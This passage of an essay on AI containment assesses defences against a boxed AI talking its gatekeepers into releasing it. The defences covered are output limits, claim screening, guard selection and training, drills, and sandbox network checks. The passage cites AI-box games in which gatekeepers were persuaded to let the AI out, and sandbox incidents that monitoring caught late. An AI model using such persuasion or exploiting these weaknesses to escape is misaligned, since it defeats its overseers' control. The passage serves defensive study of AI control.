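Restricting the AI's answers has the best theoretical support because the bound holds for any AI, but it holds only for a handful of bits. Making messages shorter and slower is a milder restriction that is easy to apply, and in the experiment it removed nearly a third of the AI's effect. A limit on the number of claims might work better than a limit on words, but nobody has tested it on gatekeepers.

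Screening what the AI writes is a limited defence against persuasion. An automatic checker could remove false statements, and Hackenburg and colleagues used one to analyse the conversations in their study. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI that had to tell the truth could still be very convincing. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up. In earlier research that the paper cites, labelling messages as written by an AI didn't make them less persuasive either.

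A laboratory could also screen the guards, but it shouldn't rely on their confidence. Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers were both sure that nothing could persuade them, and both let the AI out. Knowledge may help a little, since the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

There is little evidence on whether training helps gatekeepers resist persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1 point, which could have been chance. But the sessions trained them to persuade rather than to resist persuasion, which is what a guard needs to learn. Players of the AI-box game often advise deciding in advance to refuse whatever the AI says. That probably works for somebody whose only task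 is to refuse. It is less useful to an operator who has to take the AI's answers seriously to benefit from them. The rules of the game Tuxedage won also required the gatekeeper to take the AI's answers seriously.

Drills could measure the risk, but as with tests of sandboxes, a laboratory would need about 3,000 trials without a release to show that the release rate is below one in a thousand. At two hours per conversation, that is 6,000 hours of the guards' time. Guards who know they are in a drill may also behave differently.

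Checking a box's settings takes much less effort. Before each run, a tester can try every route to the internet from inside the box, and software can monitor the connections during the run. Anthropic says both measures would have helped reveal its problem sooner. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unsanctioned behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Anthropic's earliest incident occurred in April, and the company found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.
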